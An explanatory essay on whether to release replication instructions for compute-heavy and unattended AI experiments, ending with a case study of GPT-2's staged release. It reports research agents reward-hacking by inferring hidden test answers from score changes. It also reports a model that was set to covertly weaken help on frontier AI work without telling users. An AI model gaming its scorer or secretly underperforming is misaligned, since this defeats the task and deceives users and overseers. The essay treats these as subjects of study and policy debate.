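# The Risks and Norms of Releasing Replication Instructions for Compute-Heavy AI Experiments

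## What replication instructions contain and why their release is disputed

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a study from that April in which nine copies of the company's Claude model spent five days coming up with and testing ideas for an open problem in AI safety, without a set plan from the researchers. Anthropic publicly released the code, the datasets and the agents' starting prompts.

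Replication instructions are everything that researchers release so that others can repeat an experiment: code, settings, data, the prompts for any AI agents, the hardware needed and the likely cost. Most sciences expect researchers to release something similar. In AI, people hesitate to release instructions for two kinds of experiment. A compute-heavy experiment uses so much computing power that the cost limits who can repeat it. In an unattended run, an AI agent (a language model with tools, able to act over many steps) chooses and carries out steps for hours or days without a person approving them. Critics of release fear that published instructions may help somebody build something harmful, or lead somebody to start a run that they cannot contain. Defenders answer that without the instructions, nobody outside the original team can tell whether the result is true.

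### Repeating, reproducing, replicating

Three words for doing an experiment again are easy to mix up. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, a guide from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, separates them by who does the work and with what:

- Repeatability: researchers can reliably repeat their own computation.
- Reproducibility: an independent group can get the same result using the original authors' artifacts, meaning the software, scripts and data that the authors made for the study or that the experiment produced.
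- Replicability: an independent group can get the same result using artifacts that it develops entirely by itself.

ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020 to match usage in other sciences (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020), so readers of older papers have to check the dates. Some writers still use the earlier definitions, including Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) in *Reproducibility*.

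In ACM's current terms, released code makes reproduction possible. When a paper is published with nothing attached, outsiders can only attempt replication, which takes longer. Replication is in one way the better test, though, because a group that writes its own code does not inherit bugs from the original code.

### The layers of a release

A full release would include the paper's prose, code, settings, data, agent prompts, the research harness, logs and trained weights, but few releases have all eight layers.

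Prose alone can be enough. Thareja, Ruth and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed*, had an AI coding agent repeat several published studies, four of them about how internet traffic shares a congested link. For one of the four the agent had only the PDF. It rebuilt the experiment from the text and figures, with a human researcher settling unclear parameters, and its 490 runs supported the original conclusion. (A network test is a long way from training a language model, so this is weak evidence about compute-heavy work.)

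Code removes guesswork about how a method was implemented. Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that different implementations of the same learning algorithm can often perform quite differently, so anyone who rewrites a method from its description may end up testing a different one.

Settings include the software versions, the hardware, the time limits and the numbers that researchers fix before a run, and they can decide the result. In another of the traffic studies, Thareja and colleagues ran a newer version of the network software than the original had used, and concluded that their data could not confirm the original claim. Hardware matters too. SkyPilot, which makes a tool for launching jobs on rented computers, let an agent tune a small language model in five-minute experiments. One learning-rate setting sometimes won on Nvidia's H100 chip but consistently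 lost on the faster H200, probably because the faster chip fits more training into five minutes.

Missing data can stop a replication. Thareja and colleagues could not fully replicate a genomics study because the original team had not deposited all its data or the order in which it ran its programs, and some of the conclusions remain unchecked.

For an unattended run, the agent's prompt takes the place of a laboratory protocol. *EnvOpt* (2026) prints its research agent's instructions in full. They include a warning that no human is watching, an order not to stop early or ask for confirmation, and a rule to keep trying changes until the agent runs out of ideas or budget. The agent must also treat a single improvement as the start of the work, which suggests that agents otherwise tend to stop after one.

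The research harness is the software around the model that provides its tools, runs its work loop, defines the score it tries to improve and sets its limits. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of Anthropic's study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a harness that gave each agent a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. The harness also had a shared forum, a store for code and a remote server that scored the agents' predictions, which kept the right answers out of the sandboxes. The researchers kept the important logs outside the sandboxes too, so that an agent could not delete them by accident. Because most of the safety measures are in the harness, leaving it out of a release can make a replication more dangerous as well as less faithful.

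Logs record what happened in an experiment, including the failures. Wen and colleagues value them because researchers usually publish only what worked, so the next group repeats the same failures. Logs also allow some checking without a rerun. *Logical AI OS* (2026), a study of software that steers how a model follows instructions, includes its prompts, answers and verdicts but not the steering software, so an outsider can re-check the grading but cannot regenerate the answers. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), which tests coding agents on breaking into deliberately vulnerable practice systems, includes its harness code and settings but only a few redacted logs, because the full set would give readers a collection of working attacks.

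Weights are a model's trained parameters. Anyone who has them can skip the training, which is often the expensive part. Wen and colleagues ran their experiments on two small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so others can start with the same models. The agents doing the research ran on Claude. Anthropic sells access to Claude but doesn't release its weights, so an outsider has to pay for access or substitute another model.

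### What it costs to follow them

Autoresearch, a package from March 2026, is at the cheap end. Karpathy (2026) describes an agent that experiments overnight on a small language model using a single GPU, the type of chip on which most AI training runs. SkyPilot puts the rent of a suitable GPU at about $2 an hour, so eight hours cost about $16, plus fees for the agent's own model. Instructions that cost so little to run spread quickly. By 7 April, the software company Red Hat (2026) had repackaged autoresearch for its own platform and run 198 experiments with no human intervention.

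In a larger study, *Athanor* (2026), agents spent four days and about $11,800 looking for better ways to refine an already trained model. Their own reasoning accounted for 9% of the cost, and GPU time for the rest. Most of the money went to the search, with $10,300 spent before the first evaluation of the entry they finally submitted. Repeating the whole search would cost the full sum again, but someone who started from the finished recipe could avoid much of that expense. For misuse, the relevant cost is that of reproducing the result, which can be far lower than the cost of repeating the search.

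In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for governments, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, computing power and talent. They estimate that costs have grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. They conclude that independent scientific replication is too expensive to be possible, which limits how closely outsiders can examine particular technical decisions. Secrecy is another obstacle, since companies seldom disclose what is in their training data and keep in-house some systems that are more capable than those the public can use.

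Good replication instructions could save a copier part of the staff cost of developing a model, but the final training run would still need the chips. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) attributes 29–49% of the development cost of several well-known models, including GPT-4, to research and development staff.

Experiments range in cost from $16 to hundreds of millions of dollars, a factor of more than ten million, and an argument that holds for the cheapest may fail for the most expensive. Almost anybody can check or misuse an overnight run, but hardly anybody can do either with a frontier training run.

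### Three different worries

People who object to a release may be worried about misuse, accidents or acceleration, and a measure that reduces one worry can make another worse.

Misuse means that someone deliberately follows the instructions and they work. How bad that is depends on what the experiment produces and on counterfactual availability, which is how easily the same person could have got the knowledge elsewhere. Break-in logs are much more worrying than a better learning rate for a small language model, which is barely a concern. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, cites Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe's 2020 argument that whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders more depends on the field, and that AI should not simply adopt the disclosure practices of software security. The survey also notes that no public benchmark yet measures this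 balance for agents that carry out the whole research cycle themselves. Claims to know which side gains therefore rest on analogy. The usual remedy is to withhold the dangerous layer of the instructions or restrict who gets it.

Someone who repeats an unattended run in good faith can still cause an accident if the agent does something nobody wanted. *AIM* (2026), which presents a system for automated research, lists insecure code, exploitation of the program that checks the answers, and unintended behaviour among the risks. Its experiments ran in isolated containers, but it warns that such safeguards cannot eliminate all risks. In a mild case from Anthropic's study, which Wen and colleagues had not predicted, some agents worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured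 score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

To prevent accidents, it usually helps to publish more, including the limits on the agent, the failures seen so far, and the conditions for stopping a run. Someone who copies a prompt that forbids the agent to pause, and then improvises the harness, is running the agent without the original safeguards. A laboratory that withholds its harness to prevent misuse may make that outcome more likely.

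Acceleration is the worry that publication speeds up AI development in general. If a recipe helps everybody train better models sooner, people who think the field already moves too fast have a reason to object, even if nobody misuses it or causes an accident. Wen and colleagues recommend detailed logs partly because the logs could serve as training data for future research agents, which is what these critics fear. Neither sandboxes nor vetting recipients would address this worry, because established laboratories would pass the vetting and are the best placed to use what they receive.

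The worries don't apply equally to Anthropic's own release. A method for using a weaker model to train a stronger one is of little use to a criminal, but the agents might still game the score when someone reruns them. The worry about acceleration is stronger, because much of the harness could be reused for other research problems that have a numerical score.

### The case for release

The oldest argument for release is that published results are often wrong. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, who reported that annual growth falls by about two percent once a country's external debt reaches 60% of national output. Governments that wanted budget cuts drew on this result, though how much it changed policy is debatable. When other economists later tried to replicate the result, they found missing data and errors in the calculations,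 and the corrected figures showed no common trend across developed countries.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe an eight-year project in cancer biology that set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. Only 2% of the studies had open data, and none came with a protocol complete enough to work from. The project repeated 50 of the experiments and found effects that were on average 85% smaller than in the originals. In AI, where the literature is growing faster than in most fields, they fear that policymakers will act on papers that nobody has checked.

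AI experiments should be easier to check because they consist of code, data and models, all of which people can copy. Nguyen credits careful AI research with comparatively high reproducibility for that reason. He also notes that a rerun can show that a result was not a fluke without showing that the conclusion drawn from it holds in other settings. Conclusions about which method is best often change when the conditions do, and testing different conditions takes many runs, which are too expensive when the experiment is compute-heavy. Anthropic accordingly asked others who try automated research to test its agents' ideas on data that the agents had not seen.

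Release also lets outsiders scrutinize AI developers. A developer knows what went into its training data, which safety problems came up and how the model did in internal tests. Bengio and colleagues observe that much of this stays undisclosed, so policymakers sometimes lack evidence they need for decisions. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams warn that companies can exploit this gap to shape the rules meant to bind them. *Autonomous Research Agents* compares withholding a codebase, which prevents others from reproducing a scientific claim, to giving outside evaluators only brief and restricted access to a model, which prevents them from confirming a safety claim. It cites Charnock and colleagues, who argue that evaluators with restricted access miss more problems. No outsider could afford to rerun a frontier model's training, so the most useful layers for this scrutiny are the data, logs and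 weights, which people can inspect without a rerun.

The last argument for release is that it helps researchers with little money. According to *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026), the cost of frontier training creates barriers for small laboratories, startups, universities and people working alone. Open models lower these barriers only in part, because their users still need computing power, storage and engineering skill. A published recipe helps such groups most when the experiment is small. Each training run in Anthropic's study took less than two hours, and a group that starts from finished methods avoids paying for the search that found them. The argument is much weaker for a frontier recipe, because the readers who could afford to follow it are rival companies and governments. A university group would get more from weights it can run.

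## Arguments about whether publishing a recipe adds risk

Publishing a recipe adds risk only if it changes what somebody can do. Readers who could have worked out the recipe alone gain little from it, and those who can't afford to follow it gain nothing until the price falls. Most of the disagreement is over how many people could afford to follow the recipe but couldn't have worked it out alone, what they would do with it, and how much publishing it would also help others to stop them.

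### Attackers and defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that decide whether a publication helps people who want to misuse a technology more than it helps people who want to prevent misuse. The paper followed a dispute over GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI at first withheld. Both sides had borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the maker before the public. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the same practices would suit AI.

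Shevlane and Dafoe argue that an attacker's gain from a publication depends on "counterfactual possession", meaning whether the attacker would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing of it from other attackers. They deliberately leave out the possibility that other researchers would publish it. Researchers often say that their own paper changes nothing because another group will soon publish the same result, but if every group reasoned like this, all of them would publish. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask instead what decision they would like the whole field to take. That is a sensible way to choose a norm, but it overstates what a single release adds when most of its contents are already in other papers, which a broader notion of counterfactual availability would count.

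The attacker must also be able to use the knowledge. This depends on whether attackers will read and understand the paper, whether it contains everything they need or only one piece of a large project, and whether they can use defensive knowledge, such as the design of a detector, to evade the detector.

Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. This zone differs for the idea, the code and the weights. The idea matters most to experts who nearly had it themselves. Code matters most to less skilled people, because experts can rebuild it from the paper. Weights matter most to people who can't pay for training, so they are more useful to a copier when the experiment is compute-heavy. AI researchers have tended to share all three for scientific reasons. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of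 Intelligence*, compares a researcher's code to a biologist's lab notebook, which colleagues need in order to check the work, but strangers can also put AI code directly to use.

For defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask:

- Would defenders have had the insight, or noticed the danger, without the publication?
- Are they able to use it?
- How many more people will work on a defence because of it?
- Does an effective defence exist?
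- How hard is it to get the defence to everyone who needs it?

The case for publishing is strong for software flaws, because programmers can often write a patch that removes the flaw within weeks, and automatic updates carry it to users. The case is weaker in other fields. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. The case is weaker still for uranium enrichment, since publishing a centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone protect themselves from one.

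Shevlane and Dafoe think AI often resembles the locks more than the software. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to pose as a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Detectors offer limited help, because attackers can train their systems to evade them and screening every call would be expensive and intrusive. Large technology companies, which do much of the defending, also employ enough AI researchers to make many of the discoveries themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication helps misuse more than protection in a significant fraction of cases.

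Their conclusion depends on the premise that AI misuse works through social habits, which change slowly. This was a natural assumption in 2020, when people worried about fake text and fake voices. It fits less well with agents that break into computers, like those in *Baselines Before Architecture*, because people can patch software, although each patch closes only one hole and the agent can look for another. If defenders regularly used published attack recipes to fix more than attackers broke, the conclusion would be wrong for research on such agents, though it might still hold for voice cloning.

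### A simple estimate

Most of these factors fit into a rough formula:

added harm = (extra people able to run the experiment × chance that each uses it harmfully × harm per use) − harm averted by scrutiny

"Extra" means people who can run the experiment only because of the release, so the first number already excludes those who could run it anyway and those who lack the skill to run it even with the recipe. The harm averted includes harm prevented by defences that readers build and by errors that they catch before anyone relies on the result. Shevlane and Dafoe do not make this calculation, and every number in this table is invented.

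| Experiment (invented numbers) | Extra people | Chance of harmful use | Harm per use | Harm averted | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight tuning of a small model | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 | −$150,000 |
| Agent that breaks into software | 500 | 1 in 100 | $1 million | $2 million | +$3 million |
| Frontier training recipe | 5 | 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $100 million | +$400 million |

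The first experiment has by far the most new users, but publishing it still reduces harm on balance because those users can do so little with it.

In the second row, suppose half of the 500 people could have found an equally good agent elsewhere. The net harm drops from $3 million to $500,000. Now suppose the team publishes the code but withholds its working attacks, so only 100 extra people can get the agent to work. Their misuse does $1 million of harm. Outsiders can check less of the work, so perhaps they avert only $1.5 million of harm, but the release still does $500,000 more good than harm. Partial release makes sense when the withheld part is more useful to attackers than to the people checking the work.

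The third row depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure. If the chance of harmful use is 1 in 1,000, misuse costs $50 million and publication has a net benefit of $50 million. Two people who agree on everything else could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to publish a frontier recipe, and neither could show the other was wrong.

The calculation should also include accidents. Suppose that each of the 10,000 people in the first row has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that costs $20,000. Accidents then add $200,000 of harm, so the release adds $50,000 overall instead of reducing harm by $150,000. If a published harness halved the chance of an accident, the release would reduce harm by $50,000. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework could extend to accidents of this kind, though here the fault is in the technology itself, so the researchers can delay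 publication until they have fixed it.

### How long a high price protects anyone

More people can run an experiment as it gets cheaper, and researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has tried to measure how fast this happens. Its paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or roughly a threefold fall each year. If that yearly fall continued, a hypothetical training run that costs $1 million today would cost about $37,000 in three years ($1 million ÷ 3³).

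*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a later and higher estimate, that the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of about six each year. The paper puts 179 models on a single scale of capability and assumes that a model's score is *k* times the logarithm of its training compute, plus a term *b* for the quality of its methods and data. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year and *k* averaged 0.168, so the yearly factor is exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168). At that rate, the run would cost about $4,600 after three years.

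Both figures are very uncertain. In the NeurIPS conference version of their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues put the halving time between 2 and 22 months. The sixfold figure depends on a value of *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models. One generation implies a fourfold yearly fall and another implies a twentyfold fall.

Other estimates are higher still. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece, gives a best guess of tenfold a year when training after the main run is included. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at how quickly the compute needed to match a level others have already reached falls, which is closest to a copier's position. It forecasts a twentyfold fall over the following year. The table applies each rate, and the ends of each stated range, for three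 years.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost of a $1 million run after three years | Cost at the ends of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 times | $37,000 | $300,000 to $4 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 times | $4,600 | $1 million to $8 |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | $1,000 | $125,000 to $8 |
| MIRI | 20 times | $125 | $125,000 to 13 cents |

The 13-cent figure is too uncertain to plan around. The ranges mostly reflect a lack of data, since companies seldom disclose how much computing power they used. Still, the central estimates all point to a large fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates an improvement of about threefold a year, using a different method based on the cost of running open models.

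These rates describe the cost of reaching a given performance with the best current method. Somebody who follows a three-year-old recipe exactly needs as much computing power as the original experiment used, and saves money only if chips have become cheaper. People with newer methods save the most, but they may no longer need the old recipe. Withholding it would then have delayed them, perhaps briefly.

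Small experiments probably benefit less from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that at a training budget of 10^16 operations, which is tiny by current standards, better algorithms may have brought only a twentyfold gain, less than the gain from better hardware. According to Epoch AI, extending the same results to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, but the experiments stopped at 10^18, so most of that range is extrapolation. Epoch AI also attributes much of the measured progress to better training data, including text written by larger models. A copier can use model-written text this way only with access to a stronger model's output.

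High cost is therefore a good argument for publishing a recipe only if the cost stays high for as long as the recipe is dangerous. A yearly fall of less than twofold would support the argument, but the central estimates above count against it. Cost remains a barrier for longer with the largest runs. At the threefold rate, a $500 million run would still cost $18.5 million after three years. At the sixfold rate it would cost $2.3 million, which is cheap for a company but out of reach for most individuals. Epoch AI warns that if better methods spread easily, novices might be able to train a model that helps with bioweapons soon after the first such model appears.

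### Sharing what agents can do

The formula has no term for acceleration. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) argues that people worry too much about acceleration from sharing information about what language-model agents can do. He wrote at the request of ARC Evals, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, but gave his own views. The information he wanted to share included test tasks, results and accounts of agents' strengths and weaknesses. It also included details of agent design that are hard to separate from the results, even if they slightly improve on the best existing agents.

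In 2023, companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. Christiano argued that if they neglected the software that turns those models into agents, easy improvements would accumulate until somebody made them all in a rush. Making some of them early would leave fewer for later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would delay later progress by half a day, and considered anything from 0 to 0.9 of a day reasonable. He also thought a day gained later was worth about twice as much as a day lost earlier, because researchers would have more powerful systems to study and governments would be paying more attention.

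On those guesses, the world breaks even, because it loses one day now and gets back half a day that is worth twice as much. It would lose the whole day if it got nothing back, and would gain the equivalent of 0.8 of a present day if it got back 0.9 of a day.

Christiano also argued that knowing what agents can do has benefits. Developers who underestimate their systems take too few precautions, and governments react to the abilities they know about. The people advancing AI fastest already know fairly well what it can do, so publishing mostly informs everyone else. He thought better understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent, and his "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from accelerating AI.

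Two of Christiano's supporting premises are less plausible now. The first was that agents might be underfunded. Willison's weblog (2026) shows an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Christiano himself expected well-funded areas to give back less time, possibly a negative amount. The second premise was that agents could become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared. Agents in Anthropic's study have since gamed their scorer, though only mildly.

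Neither problem undermines his main premise, that information about capabilities changes what outsiders do more than it speeds up insiders. The premise would be wrong if laboratories redirected their research after reading published evaluations while regulators and safety teams carried on as before. Even if he is right, his argument supports releasing some layers more than others. Logs, test tasks and results are the kind of information he had in mind. A harness that makes agents better at research is closer to deliberately improving agents, which he was ambivalent about.

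### Keeping almost everything private

By 2024 some people worried about AI takeover held a much stricter view, that almost all ideas about AI should stay private. They see safety as a race between people trying to build very powerful AI and people trying to make it safe. The first group is larger and has far more money. Both groups can read the same papers, and nearly every insight is of some use to both, so they argue that publication helps the larger group more. They apply this argument even to research on how models work internally, which many people regard as safety work.

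On this view, researchers should discuss their ideas only with trusted colleagues, and with no one if they have no such colleagues. The fact that an idea is already public does not excuse publishing it again, because repeating it brings it to more people's attention. Even a paper that makes little difference matters, because the overall risk is the sum of many small contributions. Supporters accept that secrecy would slow safety research too, but they prefer that to the present openness.

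Critics reply that it is hard to come up with ideas that greatly help AI development. Laboratories already have more ideas than they can test but don't know which ones work, and they ignore most ideas that arrive without evidence. Critics add that researchers who are afraid to talk about capabilities will think less clearly about safety.

That argument works well for speculative essays but is weak for replication instructions. A recipe with code, settings and results is evidence that an idea works. It also spares the reader the trial and error, which took up most of the budget in *Athanor*.

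The strict view is right only if people building powerful AI gain more from a typical publication than safety researchers do. Researchers could test part of this premise by tracing who uses published safety research and what they use it for. If safety teams were the main users, the case for secrecy about almost everything would fail, although particular recipes might still be worth withholding. But such a study would miss laboratories' private use of the research, which supporters of secrecy expect to cause most of the damage.

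### Secrecy and the leading laboratories

Critics of secrecy object that it concentrates power in the companies already ahead, because a laboratory can keep using a method it doesn't publish. This objection came up in June 2026 in an argument over who may use a model for AI research. Anthropic had disclosed that its new model, Claude Fable 5, would deliberately give weaker help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, without telling the user. The company said this would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms of service, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

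Willison collects the passage and a reply to it by Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI. Howard proposed that the lab with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to it. Anthropic had chosen the reverse, and so, he wrote, "the AI frontier advances, & power imbalance increases." Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself and would rather let as many people as possible take part in AI's self-improvement. But he argued that a company that does want a slowdown, and has the best model, should first stop its own staff from using that model for frontier research.

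Howard's rule would prevent any laboratory from using its own lead to extend it, but it would not keep the frontier where it is "by definition", as he claimed. A rival could use the best model to build a better one, moving the frontier. The rule would then apply to that rival, but progress would continue.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, said that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress. Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible to users.

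Critics who apply this objection to recipes assume that rivals lack knowledge. Anthropic has told investors something similar. In a November 2026 video that Willison transcribes, the company describes "compute multipliers", methods that let it train the same model with less computing power, and calls them a competitive advantage that is hard to replicate. With a fourfold multiplier, 25 units of computing power do the work of 100. If the methods are hard to replicate, costs may fall more slowly for outsiders than for the laboratories that keep the best ones. The laboratories would also have a commercial reason to withhold recipes, in addition to any safety reason, and outsiders would struggle to tell why a recipe was withheld.

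However, a multiplier is of little use to somebody with hardly any chips. If rivals received a leader's recipes and stayed just as far behind, the objection would fail, because the lead would have come from chips. Even if the objection holds, a frontier recipe would spread power only to the few who can afford to follow it, and a recipe that almost anyone can run overnight gives much less power.

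## GPT-2, a model withheld and then rebuilt by outsiders

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a two-sentence opening for several coherent paragraphs, but declined to release the full version. By late August two graduate students had put a rough equivalent online. For his thesis, Shevlane interviewed OpenAI staff, people who had copied the model and researchers who objected to withholding it, so this attempt to slow copying is unusually well documented.

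### What OpenAI held back, and why

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, much as it had trained the model's predecessor, but gave it 1.5 billion parameters instead of 117 million. When OpenAI announced the model on 14 February, it warned that people could use such models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. Staff had been trying out the model for months by then. A senior employee told Shevlane that colleagues had urged him not to release it before the American midterm elections of November 2018. Around the new year, he used it to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and was startled by how good it had become.

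Besides fearing misuse, OpenAI expected later models to be more dangerous and wanted researchers to get used to withholding work before it mattered. The same employee called the decision partly symbolic. He and his colleagues were also thinking about Google, whose researchers had published a related design in January and listed generating long, realistic articles among its exciting applications. OpenAI's staff expected Google to play down the risks and wanted to frame the discussion first.

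OpenAI had two aims, to delay misuse and to change what researchers regard as normal, and it could achieve one without the other.

On 14 February OpenAI released a paper, part of the code and the smallest of four models. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the three larger models. In May it described its approach as a staged release, which means publishing in steps and pausing between them to watch for harm.

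| 2019 | OpenAI released | Others released |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | Paper, part of the code, model with 117 million parameters | |
| May | Model with 345 million | Grover's training code, smaller models and detectors |
| August | Model with 774 million | OpenGPT-2, with 1.5 billion; Nvidia's code for training a model with 8.3 billion |
| September | Nothing | Salesforce's CTRL, with 1.6 billion; the largest Grover model |
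| 5 November | Model with 1.5 billion | |

### The outsiders

In less than two months, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 but trained specifically to write fake news. In the team's tests, people rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda by human writers. The team also adapted the models to detect machine-written news. It released the detectors in every size, along with the training code and the smaller generators. It kept the largest generator off the internet, mainly to avoid upsetting colleagues who thought it dangerous. But Rowan Zellers, the lead author, sent it to researchers who emailed him, once he had looked up their names on Google. He thought the biggest danger was not releasing such models, because then nobody could study them and prepare a defence.

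Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had rebuilt the largest GPT-2 and would release it unless somebody changed his mind. He had never used the main software or the chips before, and the work took him about 200 hours. He told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had published was "basically 80% of what you need". He had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and the model's perceived danger made copying it more attractive to him.

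By the next day Leahy was on a call with Jack Clark, the head of OpenAI's policy team, who described how propagandists might use such a model. Leahy still leaned towards release. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then changed his mind. The researcher conceded that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but argued that far more powerful systems were coming, that their developers would need time to make them safe, and that the field should therefore stop discouraging caution. Leahy did not want to become famous as the first person to break the norm, so he kept his model private. It had in any case turned out much weaker than the original, which Zellers attributed mostly to too little training data.

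Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, did release their copy, OpenGPT-2, on 22 August. It predicted text slightly less well than the largest GPT-2 and better than the second largest. They had emailed GPT-2's developers for technical advice but got no answer, and they did not discuss the release with OpenAI's policy team. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, which was easier to steer than GPT-2. For example, a user could ask for text in the style of an online conspiracy-theory forum. The senior OpenAI employee admitted that the spread of such models contributed to the decision to release the full GPT-2 in November.

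### Free computing power

All these projects ran on Google's cloud. Leahy had more or less given up because the chips Google was lending him through a free research programme had too little memory. When the programme's staff asked what he was working on, he said he was trying to make GPT-2 and would need a full pod, a large cluster of Google's own AI chips (TPUs), and they gave him one. He estimated that his project used about $43,000 worth of computing power.

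The Brown students used $500,000 worth of computing power, which they also got for free. They trained ten models with different data and methods, but the first was the best, so most of the computing power was wasted. Gokaslan thought a frugal person who could wait more than a month might have done the job for under $10,000.

Gokaslan also said Google had a commercial reason to be generous. Programmers have to tailor the code for a large model to a particular type of chip, so if the first public copies of GPT-2 ran on TPUs, anyone who built on them would find it easiest to rent TPUs too. He said the programme's staff were happy to help but asked for a quiet release because Leahy's project had drawn too much attention. Nvidia, which sells rival chips, published its own training code in August but did not release the weights. Gokaslan said a high-school student with that code and enough money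 could train such a model.

Shevlane accepts most of this explanation, though it rests largely on the students' word. If the explanation is right, a high training cost protects poorly whenever companies that sell computing power have a reason to give it away. Estimates of who can afford an experiment should then include people a sponsor might fund.

### Why the delay depended on nearly everybody

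A staged release delays misuse only until somebody else releases an equivalent model, so the outcome depends on whoever worries least about the risk. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. As a hypothetical example, if each group able to rebuild the model has a 5% chance of releasing its copy within six months, independently of the others, the chance that ten such groups all hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With fifty groups it is about 8%.

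AI research is badly organised for this kind of restraint, as Shevlane argues. One large conference in 2020 accepted over 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations. More than half of the papers came from universities alone, and universities have little power to stop researchers from publishing. Researchers' careers depend on papers, and a claim that a model is dangerous is a good subject for a paper. The field also advances in small steps, so most of the methods needed to copy a new model are already published.

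Companies held back more reliably. Their managers can block a release, and their press officers worry about headlines. Hugging Face, then building a conversational AI system, trained its own version of GPT-2 and promised not to release a bigger model before OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 followed the same schedule out of respect for OpenAI's staff, although it thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard kept a model with 1.4 billion parameters private. These groups could cooperate without agreeing about the danger, which made their cooperation easier to get but probably also more fragile. Someone at Hugging Face told Shevlane that the company had assumed OpenAI would release the full model soon anyway.

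OpenAI made defection more likely by giving outsiders so little access. It named only four partner groups to study the larger versions, on subjects such as bias and the detection of machine-written text. It offered Zellers's colleagues a demonstration of a smaller version, without the weights. They decided they could not do their research that way, so they built Grover. Gokaslan and Cohen had also started out wanting to study GPT-2. Wider access might have removed their reason for making a copy, but OpenAI did not trust university laboratories to keep the weights secure. Wider access would probably have made less difference to Salesforce, whose researchers argued that scientists cannot be expected to restrain themselves, and that most of a model's effects depend on what other people do with it later.

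### The argument over publication norms

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, criticised OpenAI within weeks. OpenAI had let journalists try the full model before researchers could, and had backed its warnings with only a bullet-point list of risks, so outsiders could not judge how dangerous GPT-2 was. EFF wanted at least academics to have full access. It also rejected OpenAI's use of "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, because no maker could fix society's vulnerability to fake text as it would a software flaw, and because OpenAI had given no date for a full release, only a promise to discuss its strategy again in six months.

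Delaying a model's release can lessen the risk, because people can use the time to build detectors or learn to distrust anonymous text, even if nobody can ever declare the problem fixed. EFF went too far in concluding that no period of secrecy would lessen the risk and that it would grow as powerful institutions reproduced the work. The complaint about evidence is harder to answer. A laboratory that withholds a model has to claim that the model can do something new, and rivals read this as boasting. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous best by 0.8 on a standard measure of word prediction, so now it was dangerous. OpenAI could have answered such jokes by letting more doubters test the model.

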